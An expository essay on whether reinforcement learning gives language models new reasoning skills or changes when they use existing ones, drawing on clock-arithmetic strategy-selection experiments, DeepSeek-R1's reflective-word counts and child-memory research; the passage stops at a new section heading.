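# Knowing how and knowing when: what reinforcement learning teaches a language model about using its skills

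## Having a skill and choosing when to use it

A large language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. It writes by drawing one token after another from those probabilities. Since 2024, developers have trained many of these models further with reinforcement learning (RL), which raises the probability of outputs that earn a reward. The resulting models, called reasoning models or thinking models, write out long reasoning before they answer and solve many more mathematics and programming problems than the original models.

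Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new skills or changes how often, and on which problems, it uses skills it already had. Either change can produce the same rise in a test score, so the rise alone isn't enough to tell whether the earlier model lacked a skill or seldom used it.

### One problem, several methods

On a clock with eleven hours, numbered 0 to 10, 10 plus 3 makes 2. Someone picks a hidden number *x* on this clock, adds 3, multiplies by 4, adds 9 and gets 5. What was *x*?

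Working forwards means carrying *x* through the steps as an unknown. The three steps give 4*x* + 10, which must equal 5, so 4*x* must equal 6. Because 3 times 4 makes 1 on this clock, multiplying by 3 gives *x* = 18, which is 7. Working backwards means starting from 5 and undoing the steps in reverse order. Subtracting 9 gives 7, multiplying by 3 gives 10, and subtracting 3 gives 7. With either method, the answer can be checked by running the steps on 7 and seeing whether the result is 5.

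Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, built their experiments on problems of this kind, replacing the digits with arbitrary symbols so that a model could not rely on arithmetic it had already learned. Their problems run to nine steps and more, a length at which the choice of method starts to matter. Working forwards on a hidden-number problem means carrying an algebraic expression through every step and solving an equation at the end, while working backwards takes only one small calculation at a time.

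So a model can fail by picking the awkward method. It can also pick the convenient one and botch it. Suppose it works backwards but undoes the steps in the wrong order: 5 minus 3 is 2, times 3 is 6, minus 9 is 8. The answer 8 is wrong, and the check would have exposed it, since 8 leads to 9 and not to 5. A model that was able to run the check and stopped at 8 anyway has made an error of execution and then an error of choice. ("Choice" here carries no suggestion of deliberation. It means only that the model's probabilities favour one course over another.)

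### How the models are trained and scored

Developers train a *base model* to predict the next token in a very large body of text. It continues whatever text it is given, including a question. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave six base models 500 competition problems and had another model judge whether each response answered the question or merely continued it. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the largest of the six, answered least often when given the question alone, and did better when the question was placed in a template describing a conversation between a user and an assistant. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 69.0% of a 500-problem test when given the questions alone and 0.0% with that same template. The weights were identical both times, so a base model's low score can reflect the template as much as its mathematical ability. This affects many comparisons of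 models before and after RL. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, measured one RL run that took a model from 10.8% to 91.4%, and they note that the starting model scores low under the template they used.

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) is training by imitation. Developers collect prompts *x* with good answers *y*, and adjust the model to maximise the sum of log π(*y* | *x*), where π(*y* | *x*) is the probability the model gives to answer *y* on prompt *x*. The method is called distillation when another model wrote the answers. The model learns to reproduce the methods in the examples, including methods it had never used.

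In RL, a model learns from answers it samples itself rather than from answers it is given to copy. Developers supply prompts and a reward function *R* that returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and they train the model to maximise its average reward. This works where a program can check the result, such as a number or code that must pass a set of tests. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, sampled 16 answers to each question and scored each one by its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 are right, each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, leaving aside a further reward for correct layout. Training then raises or lowers the probability of every token in an answer according to its score. The reasoning isn't graded, so an answer with a well-chosen method and a slip in the last line gets the same 0 as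 one with a hopeless method. Liu and colleagues point out that a model that never samples a correct answer gets no signal to learn from.

SFT and RL are more alike than their names suggest. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) proves that when rewards are 0 or 1, REINFORCE, the simplest RL rule for this setting, updates the model in the same direction as SFT on the model's own correct answers. The two updates differ only in size, by a factor equal to the fraction of answers that were correct. DeepSeek-AI's method differs further because it subtracts the group average, which also makes wrong answers less likely. Still, on this account, the main difference between SFT and RL is whose answers the model learns from. In RL it learns from its own, so one might expect RL to strengthen what the model already does occasionally.

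Researchers usually look for abilities that a model shows only occasionally by measuring *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If each answer is independently correct with probability *p*, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model with *p* = 0.09 usually fails on a single attempt but has a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once in 64. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys work in which base models catch up with their RL-trained versions once *k* is large. Proponents of this work conclude that RL uncovers abilities the base model already had, but the survey also reports that some RL-trained models produce solutions absent from the base model's samples.

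### DeepSeek-R1 and the word "wait"

The question became pressing in January 2025, when DeepSeek-AI published its paper on DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-AI trained one of the paper's models, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by applying RL directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base without fine-tuning it first. During training, the model's accuracy on a 2024 American high-school mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The style of its answers also changed. In one much-quoted passage, the model stops partway through an algebra problem, writes that it has reached an "aha moment" and starts the solution again.

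To track the change, DeepSeek-AI counted ten reflective words chosen by three people, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check". The count rose five- to seven-fold during training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek-AI concluded that the model had developed reflective strategies autonomously. Readers took this as a report that backtracking had emerged from RL, though DeepSeek-AI had counted words associated with backtracking rather than backtracking itself. The late spike in "wait" may also be partly due to a change at about step 8,200, when the developers doubled the maximum length of an answer and both length and accuracy jumped.

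Other teams saw similar curves. *SRPO* (2025) reports that reflection, correction and backtracking grew more frequent over an RL run, and takes this as evidence that the model had developed an ability to verify its own work. It is disputed whether an increase in how often a model does these things shows that it has gained a new ability.

Liu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1-Zero was trained from, on their 500 problems and found that it already wrote a fair number of self-reflections. In one response, it interrupts its answer to a question about Pascal's triangle to remark that it is overthinking. R1-Zero reflected more often, but reflecting did not necessarily go with higher accuracy. Kou and colleagues then traced the word "wait" through the training histories of open models. In 18 RL runs that started from models without the word, accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage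 points, but "wait" stayed below one occurrence in 20,000 tokens in 17 of them. Where the word did appear, it had nearly always come from earlier training data. This is good evidence about where the word comes from but weaker evidence about reflection, because, as Kou and colleagues concede, a model can reconsider a step without announcing it. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) argues for the stronger thesis stated in its title.

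### Accuracy as choice and execution

To separate "how" from "when" it helps to write accuracy as a sum. Let *k* run over the strategies open to a model on problem *x*. Then

accuracy(*x*) = Σₖ *s*(*k*, *x*) · *a*(*k*, *x*)

where *s*(*k*, *x*) is the chance that the model chooses strategy *k* on that problem and *a*(*k*, *x*) is the chance that strategy *k*, once chosen, leads to the right answer. The *s* terms make up the model's *selection policy*, and the *a* terms are *execution*.

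Suppose a model solves the clock problem 30% of the time when it works forwards and 90% of the time when it works backwards, and it chooses between the two methods by coin toss.

| | Chooses forwards | Chooses backwards | Forwards succeeds | Backwards succeeds | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Only choice changes | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
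| Only execution changes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Both change | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.888 |

Training can raise accuracy to 84% by making the model better at using its strategies or by making it choose the better strategy more often, and the score doesn't show which happened. Pass@k doesn't show it either, because it depends only on the overall probability of a correct answer. A strategy chosen one time in ten that works nine times in ten adds as much to that probability as one chosen nine times in ten that works once in ten. Telling the two changes apart requires checking which strategy each answer used.

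In the last row, the two changes together add only 28.8 points, although each alone adds 24, because better forward work matters little to a model that rarely works forwards. If we credit choice first, it gets 24 points and execution gets 4.8; if we credit execution first, the figures swap. So the percentage of an improvement that a study assigns to choice depends partly on which change it credits first.

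The formula also suggests what RL should do. If the choice among strategies is an ordinary softmax, the function language models use to turn internal scores into probabilities, then raising the score of strategy *k* changes accuracy at the rate *s*ₖ(*a*ₖ − *A*), where *A* is the current accuracy. Strategies that succeed more often than the model's average should become more likely, and the rest less likely. But this rate is also proportional to *s*ₖ, so the push towards a rarely used strategy is weak. In the example, the push towards working backwards starts at 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, while for a perfect strategy that the model chose once in a thousand attempts it would be 0.0004. Execution also depends on *s*ₖ, since improving *a*ₖ raises accuracy at the rate *s*ₖ. A rarely used skill therefore gets little practice, which is one reason to expect the mix of strategies before RL to matter a great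 deal.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues distinguish "strategy selection", in which RL routes problems to reasoning patterns the model already has, from "strategy improvement", in which RL makes such a pattern work better. The two correspond closely to *s* and *a*, respectively. Based on experiments with a small model doing clock arithmetic, they suggest that the rise of backtracking in DeepSeek-R1 could be a by-product of selection, since the visible traces of a strategy become more common if it succeeds on the training problems.

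The formula assumes that each answer follows one strategy, but real answers often start one way and switch. We can treat "start forwards, give up, go backwards" as its own strategy and the sum stays true, but the list of strategies gets long and it becomes less clear which one an answer followed. The line between choice and execution also depends on how finely we divide strategies. Suppose a model starts checking every step as it works backwards. Its execution has improved if we count working backwards as one strategy, but its choice has changed if we count working backwards with and without checks as two. Neither description is wrong, and I suspect that some disagreements about what RL teaches come from dividing strategies differently.

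### Using a skill more, and using it in the right place

Because *s* depends on the problem, a selection policy can change in two ways. It can change in *readiness*, which is how easily the model uses a skill at all, or in *discrimination*, which is how well its use of the skill tracks the places where the skill helps. Suppose the example also includes a second kind of problem, which gives the starting number and asks for the result, and that the odds reverse for this kind, so that forwards succeeds 90% of the time and backwards 30%. Half the problems are of each kind. A model that works backwards with the same probability on every problem scores 60% overall, whatever that probability is, because each gain on one kind is offset by an equal loss on the other. A model that matches the method to the kind of problem scores 90%, so only discrimination raises the score in this example.

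Kou and colleagues measured how readily OLMo-3 writes "wait" and how well the word signals an error. OLMo-3 is an open model whose developers released checkpoints from every stage of training. Kou and colleagues had the model continue two versions of a solution's opening steps, one correct and one with a planted arithmetic error. Before RL, "wait" appeared within two sentences after 47.1% of the faulty openings and 19.9% of the correct ones. After RL, the figures were 73.7% and 25.4%. The researchers summarised the change with two statistics from signal detection theory. Sensitivity, the gap between the two rates on a normal-curve scale, rose from 0.77 to 1.29. The criterion, which is lower when the model writes "wait" more readily, fell from 0.46 to 0.01. So the model wrote "wait" more readily after RL, and the word also became a better sign of an error. The test covers only one training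 run and planted arithmetic errors, but it separates these two changes, which a word count cannot do.

### Older versions of the distinction

Developmental psychologists faced the same problem in the 1960s when they asked why young children remember less than older ones. John Flavell proposed that young children often fail to use the memory strategies that older children use, rather than having less room in memory. Brown and DeLoache (1977) set out his terms in *Skills, Plans, and Self-Regulation*. A child has a *production deficiency* if she does not use a suitable strategy unprompted, but uses it and remembers more after training. She has a *mediational deficiency* if she uses the strategy and it does not help. In the notation above, a production deficiency is a low *s* with an adequate *a*, and a mediational deficiency is a low *a*.

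The best-known experiment is by Flavell, Beach and Chinsky (1966), and *Multilab Direct Replication of Flavell, Beach, and Chinsky (1966)* (Elliott, Morey and colleagues, 2021) describes it in detail. Sixty children, aged about 5, 7 and 10, watched an experimenter point to a series of pictures and then had to point to the same ones in order. In some trials they first waited 15 seconds under a toy space helmet with the visor down, while an experimenter practised in lip-reading watched for signs that they were naming the pictures to themselves. The five-year-olds almost never did, and the older children did so increasingly with age. The replication, run in 17 laboratories, largely upheld this pattern, except that a substantial share of the 5- and 6-year-olds named the pictures aloud at least sometimes. Those who did recalled more than those who did not. This comparison alone cannot show that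 naming caused the better recall, which is why Flavell's argument depends so heavily on the step in which someone induces the strategy.

The inducing step has its own weakness. If an adult trains a child to rehearse and her memory improves, the training may have taught her the skill rather than just prompted her to use it. Fine-tuning a language model to find out what it could already do raises the same doubt. Brown and DeLoache had a different objection, that the standard experiment records whether children use the expected strategy but not what the other children are doing. Counting "wait" has the same problem. In the 17 runs where accuracy rose sharply without the word, the models were evidently doing something that the count missed.

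In *Becoming a Strategic Reader*, the education researchers Scott Paris, Marjorie Lipson and Karen Wixson (1983) used the term *conditional knowledge* for knowing when and why to use a skill. They added it to declarative knowledge (knowing that something is so) and procedural knowledge (knowing how to do something). A pupil who knows what skimming is and how to do it may still skim a contract that needs careful reading. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to language models. It classes strategy selection as a "meta-cognitive control", a higher-order ability that governs other reasoning processes.

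RL theory has a formal counterpart to this distinction in the *options framework*, which Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh described in *Between MDPs and Semi-MDPs* (1999). An option has three parts: the situations in which an agent may start it, a policy for acting while it runs, and a rule for when it stops. A separate policy decides which option to start. In the paper's main example, an agent moves about a grid of four rooms, and each option walks it to one of the doorways. The value of a situation is the sum of each available option's value times the chance of picking it, which has the same form as the accuracy formula. Sutton, Precup and Singh also showed that an agent with accurate values does at least as well by dropping an option as soon as switching looks better as by running it to its end. Backtracking in a written solution is analogous.

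The analogy is loose because a language model keeps no separate list of options. In the standard description, given by Liu and colleagues, the state is the question plus everything written so far, and the only action is the next token. One network produces both the token that commits the answer to working backwards and the token that does the subtraction, and RL adjusts both at once. Researchers have to infer where a strategy starts and stops from the text or the model's internal activity.

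People who assess AI systems for safety also distinguish between *capability*, what a system can do when set a task under good conditions, and *propensity*, what it tends to do when it has several options. Execution falls under capability. A selection policy is harder to classify because it is a tendency, but scores on capability tests depend on it.

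## Training experiments in which the model is first given several strategies

Researchers can test whether RL improves a model's choice of strategy or its execution by fixing beforehand which strategies the model has. They write a program that solves simple problems by a known method, fine-tune a small model on the program's solutions, and then apply RL with a reward for the final answer alone. When the model's score rises, they can check which method each answer followed. Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran the most informative experiment of this type, using the relabelled clock arithmetic described above. RL taught their model which method suits which problem and made one of the methods far more reliable.

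### Two kinds of problem, two methods

Each of their prompts opens with a random relabelling of the eleven numbers, which form the finite field GF(11). In one example, 7 becomes "e10", 3 becomes "e2", 10 becomes "e8" and 4 becomes "e5". The prompt then contains either an *inversion* problem, which hides the starting number as in the previous section's puzzle, or an *evaluation* problem, which gives the starting number and asks for the result. The example is an evaluation problem that starts from e10, adds e2, adds e8 and multiplies by e5.

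Working forwards means translating the symbols and doing one small sum at a time. 7 plus 3 is 10, 10 plus 10 is 9, 9 times 4 is 3, and 3 translates back to e2. Working backwards means calling the unknown result *x* and undoing the steps until you reach the start. Undoing "times 4" means multiplying by 3, which gives 3*x*. Undoing the two additions gives 3*x* − 10 − 3, which on this clock is 3*x* + 9. That must equal the starting number, 7, so 3*x* is 9 and *x* is 3. Both methods are valid for both kinds of problem, but working forwards is awkward for inversion and working backwards is awkward for evaluation.

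Krishnamurthy and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, on 2,048 solved problems of two to five steps, half evaluation and half inversion. The solutions were all forward for the forward-only version and all backward for the backward-only version. For the mixed version, a coin toss decided the method for each problem. They then ran RL on 1,024 harder problems of six to nine steps, three times for each version.

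After fine-tuning, all three versions solved about 80% of new two-to-five-step problems, but for different reasons. The forward-only model solved nearly all the evaluation problems and 60 to 65% of the inversion problems. The backward-only model solved nearly all the inversion problems and 55 to 60% of the evaluation problems. The mixed model had both methods but chose between them without regard to the problem, so it often used the less suitable one. Overall accuracy therefore didn't show which model had the most to gain from RL.

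### What RL added

Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested the models on six-to-nine-step problems after fine-tuning, after RL on easy problems like those in the fine-tuning data, and after RL on the harder ones. The figures are percentages of problems solved in one attempt.

| Fine-tuned on | Stage | Inversion | Evaluation | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward solutions | Before RL | 38.9 | 11.9 | 24.5 |
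| | After RL on 2–5 steps | 25.6 | 10.1 | 18.4 |
| | After RL on 6–9 steps | 96.0 | 11.6 | 50.8 |
| Forward solutions | Before RL | 10.7 | 97.1 | 57.0 |
| | After RL on 2–5 steps | 9.3 | 91.7 | 48.0 |
| | After RL on 6–9 steps | 11.0 | 99.3 | 58.3 |
| Both | Before RL | 27.1 | 64.3 | 47.0 |
| | After RL on 2–5 steps | 32.2 | 91.5 | 60.0 |
| | After RL on 6–9 steps | 94.1 | 97.1 | 95.7 |

The last column is hard to compare across rows because the mix of problems seems to differ. Calculated from the other two columns, the share of inversion problems in the test was about 46% in most rows but about 53% in the rows for RL on easy problems, so it is safer to compare one problem type at a time.

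On the harder problems, RL raised the mixed model from 47.0% to 95.7%, while the models with a single method ended at 50.8% and 58.3%. RL greatly improved the backward-only model's execution on inversion, from 38.9% to 96.0%, but that model stayed at about 12% on evaluation. The forward-only model stayed at about 11% on inversion. Random guessing on an eleven-hour clock would score 9%, so on long problems each method hardly worked at all on the type of problem it was awkward for.

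The example solutions suggest one reason RL didn't repair the awkward pairings, though it greatly improved backward work on inversion. In these pairings, the solution leaves an algebraic expression almost unsimplified until near the end, then simplifies it in a line or two, which gets much harder as the number of steps grows. The reward also gives the model little to learn from. At 11% accuracy, a group of eight sampled answers contains a correct one about 60% of the time, but most of those correct answers are probably lucky guesses, and reinforcing those does not teach the model algebra.

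The run on easy problems separates the two changes. It did not improve execution, since the single-method models became slightly worse on the long problems. The mixed model still rose from 64.3% to 91.5% on evaluation, almost matching the forward-only model after the same training (91.7%), so it had evidently learned to choose the forward method for evaluation problems. On inversion it rose only from 27.1% to 32.2%. This is consistent with better selection, because the model may have chosen the backward method but still failed to carry it out reliably over six to nine steps. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that RL improves how well a model executes a strategy only when the problems are harder than those it has already learned to solve with that strategy, whereas selection can improve without harder problems.

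### Dividing the gain between choice and execution

Krishnamurthy and colleagues call routing the dominant driver of the mixed model's improvement. Their main evidence comes from a simple rule-based classifier that sorts written solutions by method. Within about 40 RL steps, the mixed model was matching method to problem. The share of answers that used the right method but reached a wrong result fell over a longer period, so execution kept improving after the choice of method had settled.

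The accuracy formula from the previous section gives a second way to test the claim. Krishnamurthy and colleagues do not make the calculation below, which uses only the accuracies in the table above. We can use each single-method model's accuracy on a problem type to estimate how often its method succeeds there. For example, the forward-only model's accuracy gives an estimate of 97.1% for forward work on evaluation. Weighting the two problem types equally, we can then compute what a model would score if it chose its method by coin toss and what it would score if it always chose the better one.

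| | Evaluation | Inversion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice, execution as before RL | 54.5 | 24.8 | 39.7 |
| Perfect choice, execution as before RL | 97.1 | 38.9 | 68.0 |
| Random choice, execution as after RL | 55.5 | 53.5 | 54.5 |
| Perfect choice, execution as after RL | 99.3 | 96.0 | 97.7 |

The top and bottom rows differ by 58 points. If choice improves first, it adds 28 points and execution adds the other 30. If execution improves first, it adds 15 and choice adds 43. Choice therefore accounts for about half to three quarters of the gain, depending on which improves first.

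Calling better choice "dominant" is therefore fair on one reading and generous on another. The model would end at 54.5% without better choice and at 68.0% without better execution, so choice matters more by that measure. But choice improved first in training, and counting the gains in that order gives it slightly less than half the credit. The split also differs between the two problem types. On evaluation problems, choice supplies nearly the whole gain in either order, because forward work was already at 97.1% before RL. On inversion problems, it supplies either 14 or 43 of the 71 points, depending on the order.

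The split between better choice and better execution also depends on problem length. At two to five steps, each method already worked nearly every time on the problems that suited it, so better choice alone could have taken the mixed model from about 80% to nearly 100%. At six to nine steps, working backward needed a lot of improvement. I expect execution's share to grow on still longer problems. Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained a mixed model on problems of up to 15 steps, and it came close to solving them all, with large gains on inversion.

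These figures assume that the mixed model carries out each method as well as a model taught that method alone, which is only roughly true. Before RL, the mixed model scored an equal-weight average of 45.7%, six points above the prediction for random choice. Picking the better method about 60% of the time would produce that score, but the model may instead have executed the methods differently, since it had seen about half as many examples of each. After RL it averaged 95.6%, two points below the prediction for perfect choice. The assumption seems good enough for a division into halves and quarters, but I wouldn't rely on it for a difference of five points.

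### Does the model route, or just favour one method?

A rise in accuracy on a balanced set of problems could come from a general preference among strategies that happens to earn reward. To check, Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran RL on sets in which 75% or 90% of the problems were evaluation problems. The mixed model again reached near-perfect accuracy, and its share of forward solutions settled at the share of evaluation problems in the set.

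The 90–10 case is the most informative. If the model had only become readier to work forwards everywhere, it would have solved almost all the evaluation problems and about a tenth of the rest, or roughly 90% in total. Routing each problem to the right strategy adds only about eight points, but RL still taught the model to do it. In the terms of the previous section, the model gained discrimination. Someone who counted only forward solutions would have seen them rise from half to nine tenths and might have reported that RL had taught the model to prefer working forwards. Krishnamurthy and colleagues call such a rise "strategy amplification".

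However, the routing they found has an easy cue. An inversion prompt asks for an unknown element *x*, while an evaluation prompt gives a starting number and asks for the result. A model can tell the two apart from the wording, before doing any mathematics. In a contest problem, the features that make one method better than another may appear only after some work.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues' main findings held when they changed the clock to thirteen hours. They also varied the learning rate, the size of the groups of sampled answers, and the strength of the *KL penalty*, a term in many RL objectives that penalizes moving far from the starting model's probabilities. At the standard learning rate, the mixed model ended between 96% and 98% in all four combinations of the other two settings. At five times that rate, it ended at 96% in one combination and between 51% and 54% in the other three.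 A model that used one method for everything would score about the same as those three runs, so they may have settled on one method before the model learned to route. Krishnamurthy and colleagues do not report which methods the failed runs used, and a general breakdown in training could produce similar scores.

### Chaining skills together

The same team also tested whether RL could teach a model to combine skills it already had. They built *composition* problems, which chain short evaluation and inversion parts so that the answer to one part feeds into the next. They fine-tuned one model on both ordinary problems and two-part chains, and another on only the ordinary problems, which taught both skills the chains required. They then trained both models with RL on chains of three to five parts.

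The model that had seen two-part chains improved substantially on the longer ones, while the other did not improve at all. Krishnamurthy and colleagues count the first result as strategy improvement and take the second as a sign that RL does not teach composition from scratch. They acknowledge that this is in tension with earlier work in which RL did teach models to combine skills. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) also reports that RL built higher-level strategies from simpler components.

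### When RL settles on one strategy for everything

In other controlled experiments, RL pushes a model towards a single strategy. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find the parity of a string of bits (whether it contains an odd or even number of ones). Some training examples gave long solutions, which update a running parity one bit at a time, and the others gave short solutions, which state the answer immediately. A network can easily learn the long procedure, but for strings of 50 bits it cannot in practice learn the short one, so its short answers are random guesses.

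Before RL, the models wrote long solutions in the same proportion as the training examples. If that proportion is *p*, accuracy is (1 + *p*)/2, because the long answers are always right and the short ones are right half the time. For example, accuracy is 62.5% when *p* is 25%. When Tsilivis and colleagues used greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step, models trained with *p* below one third gave short answers and did no better than chance.

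The threshold comes from the model's choice at the second token. A long solution begins with the first bit, and a short guess matches that bit by chance half the time. So once the model has written the first bit, it is either at the start of a long solution, with weight *p*, or at the end of a short guess, with weight (1 − *p*)/2. Continuing is more probable than stopping only if *p* exceeds (1 − *p*)/2, which means *p* must be above one third.

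RL moves *p* across that line quickly. In the simplest version, the model samples answers, the trainers discard the wrong ones, and the model learns to imitate the rest. Every long answer and half the short ones pass this filter, so each round doubles the odds of a long answer. When *p* starts at 1%, the odds are 1 to 99. After six rounds they are 64 to 99, which puts *p* at 39%, and greedy decoding now gives long, correct answers. The improvement comes almost entirely from selection, since the long procedure worked perfectly from the start. Rarity need not be a great obstacle, because each round multiplies the odds of one strategy over another by the ratio of their success rates, provided the samples contain some of the better strategy and the model is trained until it fits them.

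Tsilivis and colleagues also found that a model could learn to choose the long procedure before it could carry it out properly. When they began RL too early, the model's answers could grow longer without becoming correct. In a harder test, the model had to multiply seven-digit numbers after training on examples of which only 10% were worked out in full. It never learned the worked procedure before RL, and RL did not help. The results were less clear-cut with Llama 3.2 3B, an existing language model that they fine-tuned on school mathematics problems with 5% full solutions. RL soon made it as accurate as a model fine-tuned only on full solutions. It then kept improving, with answers that no longer resembled the fine-tuning examples. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that RL first drew on those examples and later on what the model had learned before fine-tuning.

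On the parity task, the long method is better for every string. A model that learned to always use it would make the best choice on every problem, so it could earn no extra reward by distinguishing between them.

Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, give a theory of how this kind of choice develops. They describe a model that first picks a reasoning pattern *r* for a question *q* and then produces an answer, and they assume that RL leaves the success rate of each pattern unchanged. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy gives each pattern a probability proportional to

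π₀(*r* | *q*) · exp(success rate of *r* / β)

where π₀ is the model before RL. Take two patterns that start out equally likely and succeed 90% and 30% of the time. With β at 0.5, the better one becomes 3.3 times as likely as the other. With β at 0.05, it becomes more than 160,000 times as likely. Chen and colleagues note that developers typically use values nearer 0.001, at which the penalty hardly restrains the choice.

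The formula describes where training would end, but getting there can take a long time. Suppose a model uses a pattern with 90% success on 5% of its attempts, one with 70% success on 70%, and one with 10% success on the remaining 25%. Its average accuracy is 56%, and RL pushes each pattern by its share times its margin over that average, as in the previous section. The push is 0.017 for the best pattern and 0.098 for the second-best, so the second-best gains nearly six times as fast. The best pattern can take over only once average accuracy has climbed close to 70%. Chen and colleagues call this the entanglement stage and prove that it can last extremely long when the best pattern starts out rare. Fine-tuning first can shorten it, because imitation sets the starting mixture directly.

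Their experiments fit the theory reasonably well. They used a language model to sort answers into patterns, and measured each pattern's success rate by giving a model the beginning of an answer in that pattern and letting it finish. After RL, models favoured the patterns with higher success rates. The success rates themselves sometimes stayed about the same, whereas the theory assumes that they always do. In the experiment by Krishnamurthy and colleagues, the success rate of backward work on long inversion problems more than doubled. Problem difficulty may explain the difference, because RL on problems of familiar difficulty also left execution unchanged in the easy-problem run.

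The formula depends on the question, *q*, so it allows for routing, in which different questions can have different best patterns. But Chen and colleagues studied one narrow family of problems at a time, such as 32 variants of a single number-theory question about coins in bags. One pattern is usually best for every problem in such a family, so their results don't show whether the model chooses a pattern to suit each question or has learned to prefer one pattern overall.

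RL does not always lead the model to the better strategy, either. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on mathematical text and several sets of solved problems, each with a recognisable style. These sets included TinyGSM, whose solutions are short computer programs; OpenMathInstruct1, which also uses code but in a different format; and OpenMathInstruct2, which uses ordinary language. They then applied RL on school word problems. With nearly every mixture of training data, the model soon wrote all its answers in one style, usually but not always the one in which it had been most accurate.

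In one pair of runs, Zhao and colleagues changed only how many times the pretraining data repeated OpenMathInstruct1. With four copies, the model used the OpenMathInstruct1 style 62% of the time and the TinyGSM style 28% of the time at the start of RL, then switched almost entirely to TinyGSM, the more accurate style. With eight copies, the starting mixture was similar and TinyGSM was again more accurate, but the model settled on OpenMathInstruct1. Its accuracy fell towards the end of RL and finished below that of the four-copy run. Zhao and colleagues regard this as a failure of RL.

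The formula with fixed success rates cannot explain a permanent preference of this kind, because a common, second-best style may grow for a while but the best one should eventually overtake it. Something else must have changed, perhaps the success rates themselves as the model practised one style more than the other. A larger model from the same study, with about a billion parameters, makes this plausible. It settled on ordinary language, which was initially its rarest style and less accurate than TinyGSM, and it ended up more accurate than the smaller model trained on the same data. A strategy's success rate before RL is therefore not always a good guide to its success rate after practice.

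The narrowing can also come from habit, when the options are about equally good. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, studied Countdown, a game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. A player can make 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9 by starting with 4 × 7 or 4 × 9, among other openings. A program can list every solution, so Zhou and Li could measure the share that a model found in 320 attempts. For one 3-billion-parameter model, that share fell from 34% early in RL to 11% at the end, even though its chance of solving a problem in one attempt rose more than fivefold.

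They then supplied the first number and operation of a solution family that the trained model rarely began. This raised its chance of finishing a valid solution in that family from 1.8% to 21.2%. With the same opening, the chance had been 11.3% early in RL. So RL had improved the model's arithmetic even in solution families it had almost stopped using, while narrowing the range of families it chose. But 21.2% is still low, so the result does not suggest that the model has a full set of working methods that it simply doesn't use. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) also reports that, after RL, a model from the same model family solved problems in fewer distinct ways in 14 of 15 comparisons.

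### What it takes to learn "when"

These results conflict less than they appear to, because RL rewards a strategy for succeeding on the training problems. If one strategy works best on all of them, as with parity, the model only has to learn which one it is. For RL to teach a model *when* to use each strategy, each must work best on some of the training problems. In the clock experiment, one strategy did far better on evaluation (roughly 99% against 12%) and the other on inversion (roughly 96% against 11%).

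Such a reversal in the data is necessary, but the model must also respond to it. A language model uses the same parameters for every problem, so training it to work forwards on one problem tends to make it work forwards more often on others. If the model had to have the same chance of working forwards on every problem, RL on the 90–10 mixture would train it to always work forwards, and accuracy would stop near 90%. To do better, the model must learn to favour different strategies for different prompts before this shared effect makes one strategy so rare that it no longer appears in the samples. After that, RL cannot learn which problems need the missing strategy.

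Some evidence suggests that gentler training helps. In one run from *Echo Chamber* with a KL penalty ten times stronger, the model still gave some of its answers in ordinary language and reached about the same accuracy on a single attempt. The failed runs at a high learning rate in the clock experiment also support this, but they are weak evidence.

A rule for when to use a strategy may fit the training problems but not hold beyond them. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to run string functions in reverse. Given a function's code and an output, the model had to supply two different inputs that would produce that output. It could work them out from the code or try whole strings until one fitted, strategies that Pang and Wang call derivation and enumeration. RL taught it to derive the inputs. On new functions of the trained kind, it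 used derivation in 85% of its answers and scored about 90%.

When Pang and Wang tested the model on three harder problem sets, with longer outputs or with functions that change the length of the string, the share of answers that used derivation fell below 50%. On the functions that change length, accuracy fell to 6%. Most failures came from the model listing candidate strings until it ran out of room. These figures alone do not show that the model could still have derived the answers, because derivation is also harder on these problems. A model that switches to guessing when a method stops working may not be choosing badly.

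Pang and Wang's remedy strengthens the case that the fault lay in how the model chose between strategies. They trained another model on an equal mixture of the original task and a variant in which each output has exactly one possible input. The variant was not clearly harder than the original task, and it resembled the harder tests less, because it asks for one answer where the tests ask for several. The model trained on the mixture was about as accurate on the original kind of problem, but on the harder sets it used derivation almost twice as often and scored much better. Their explanation is that when only one input is possible, each step of a derivation rules out far more than a guess does, so the reward favours derivation more strongly.

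## Training experiments in which a needed skill is missing or rare

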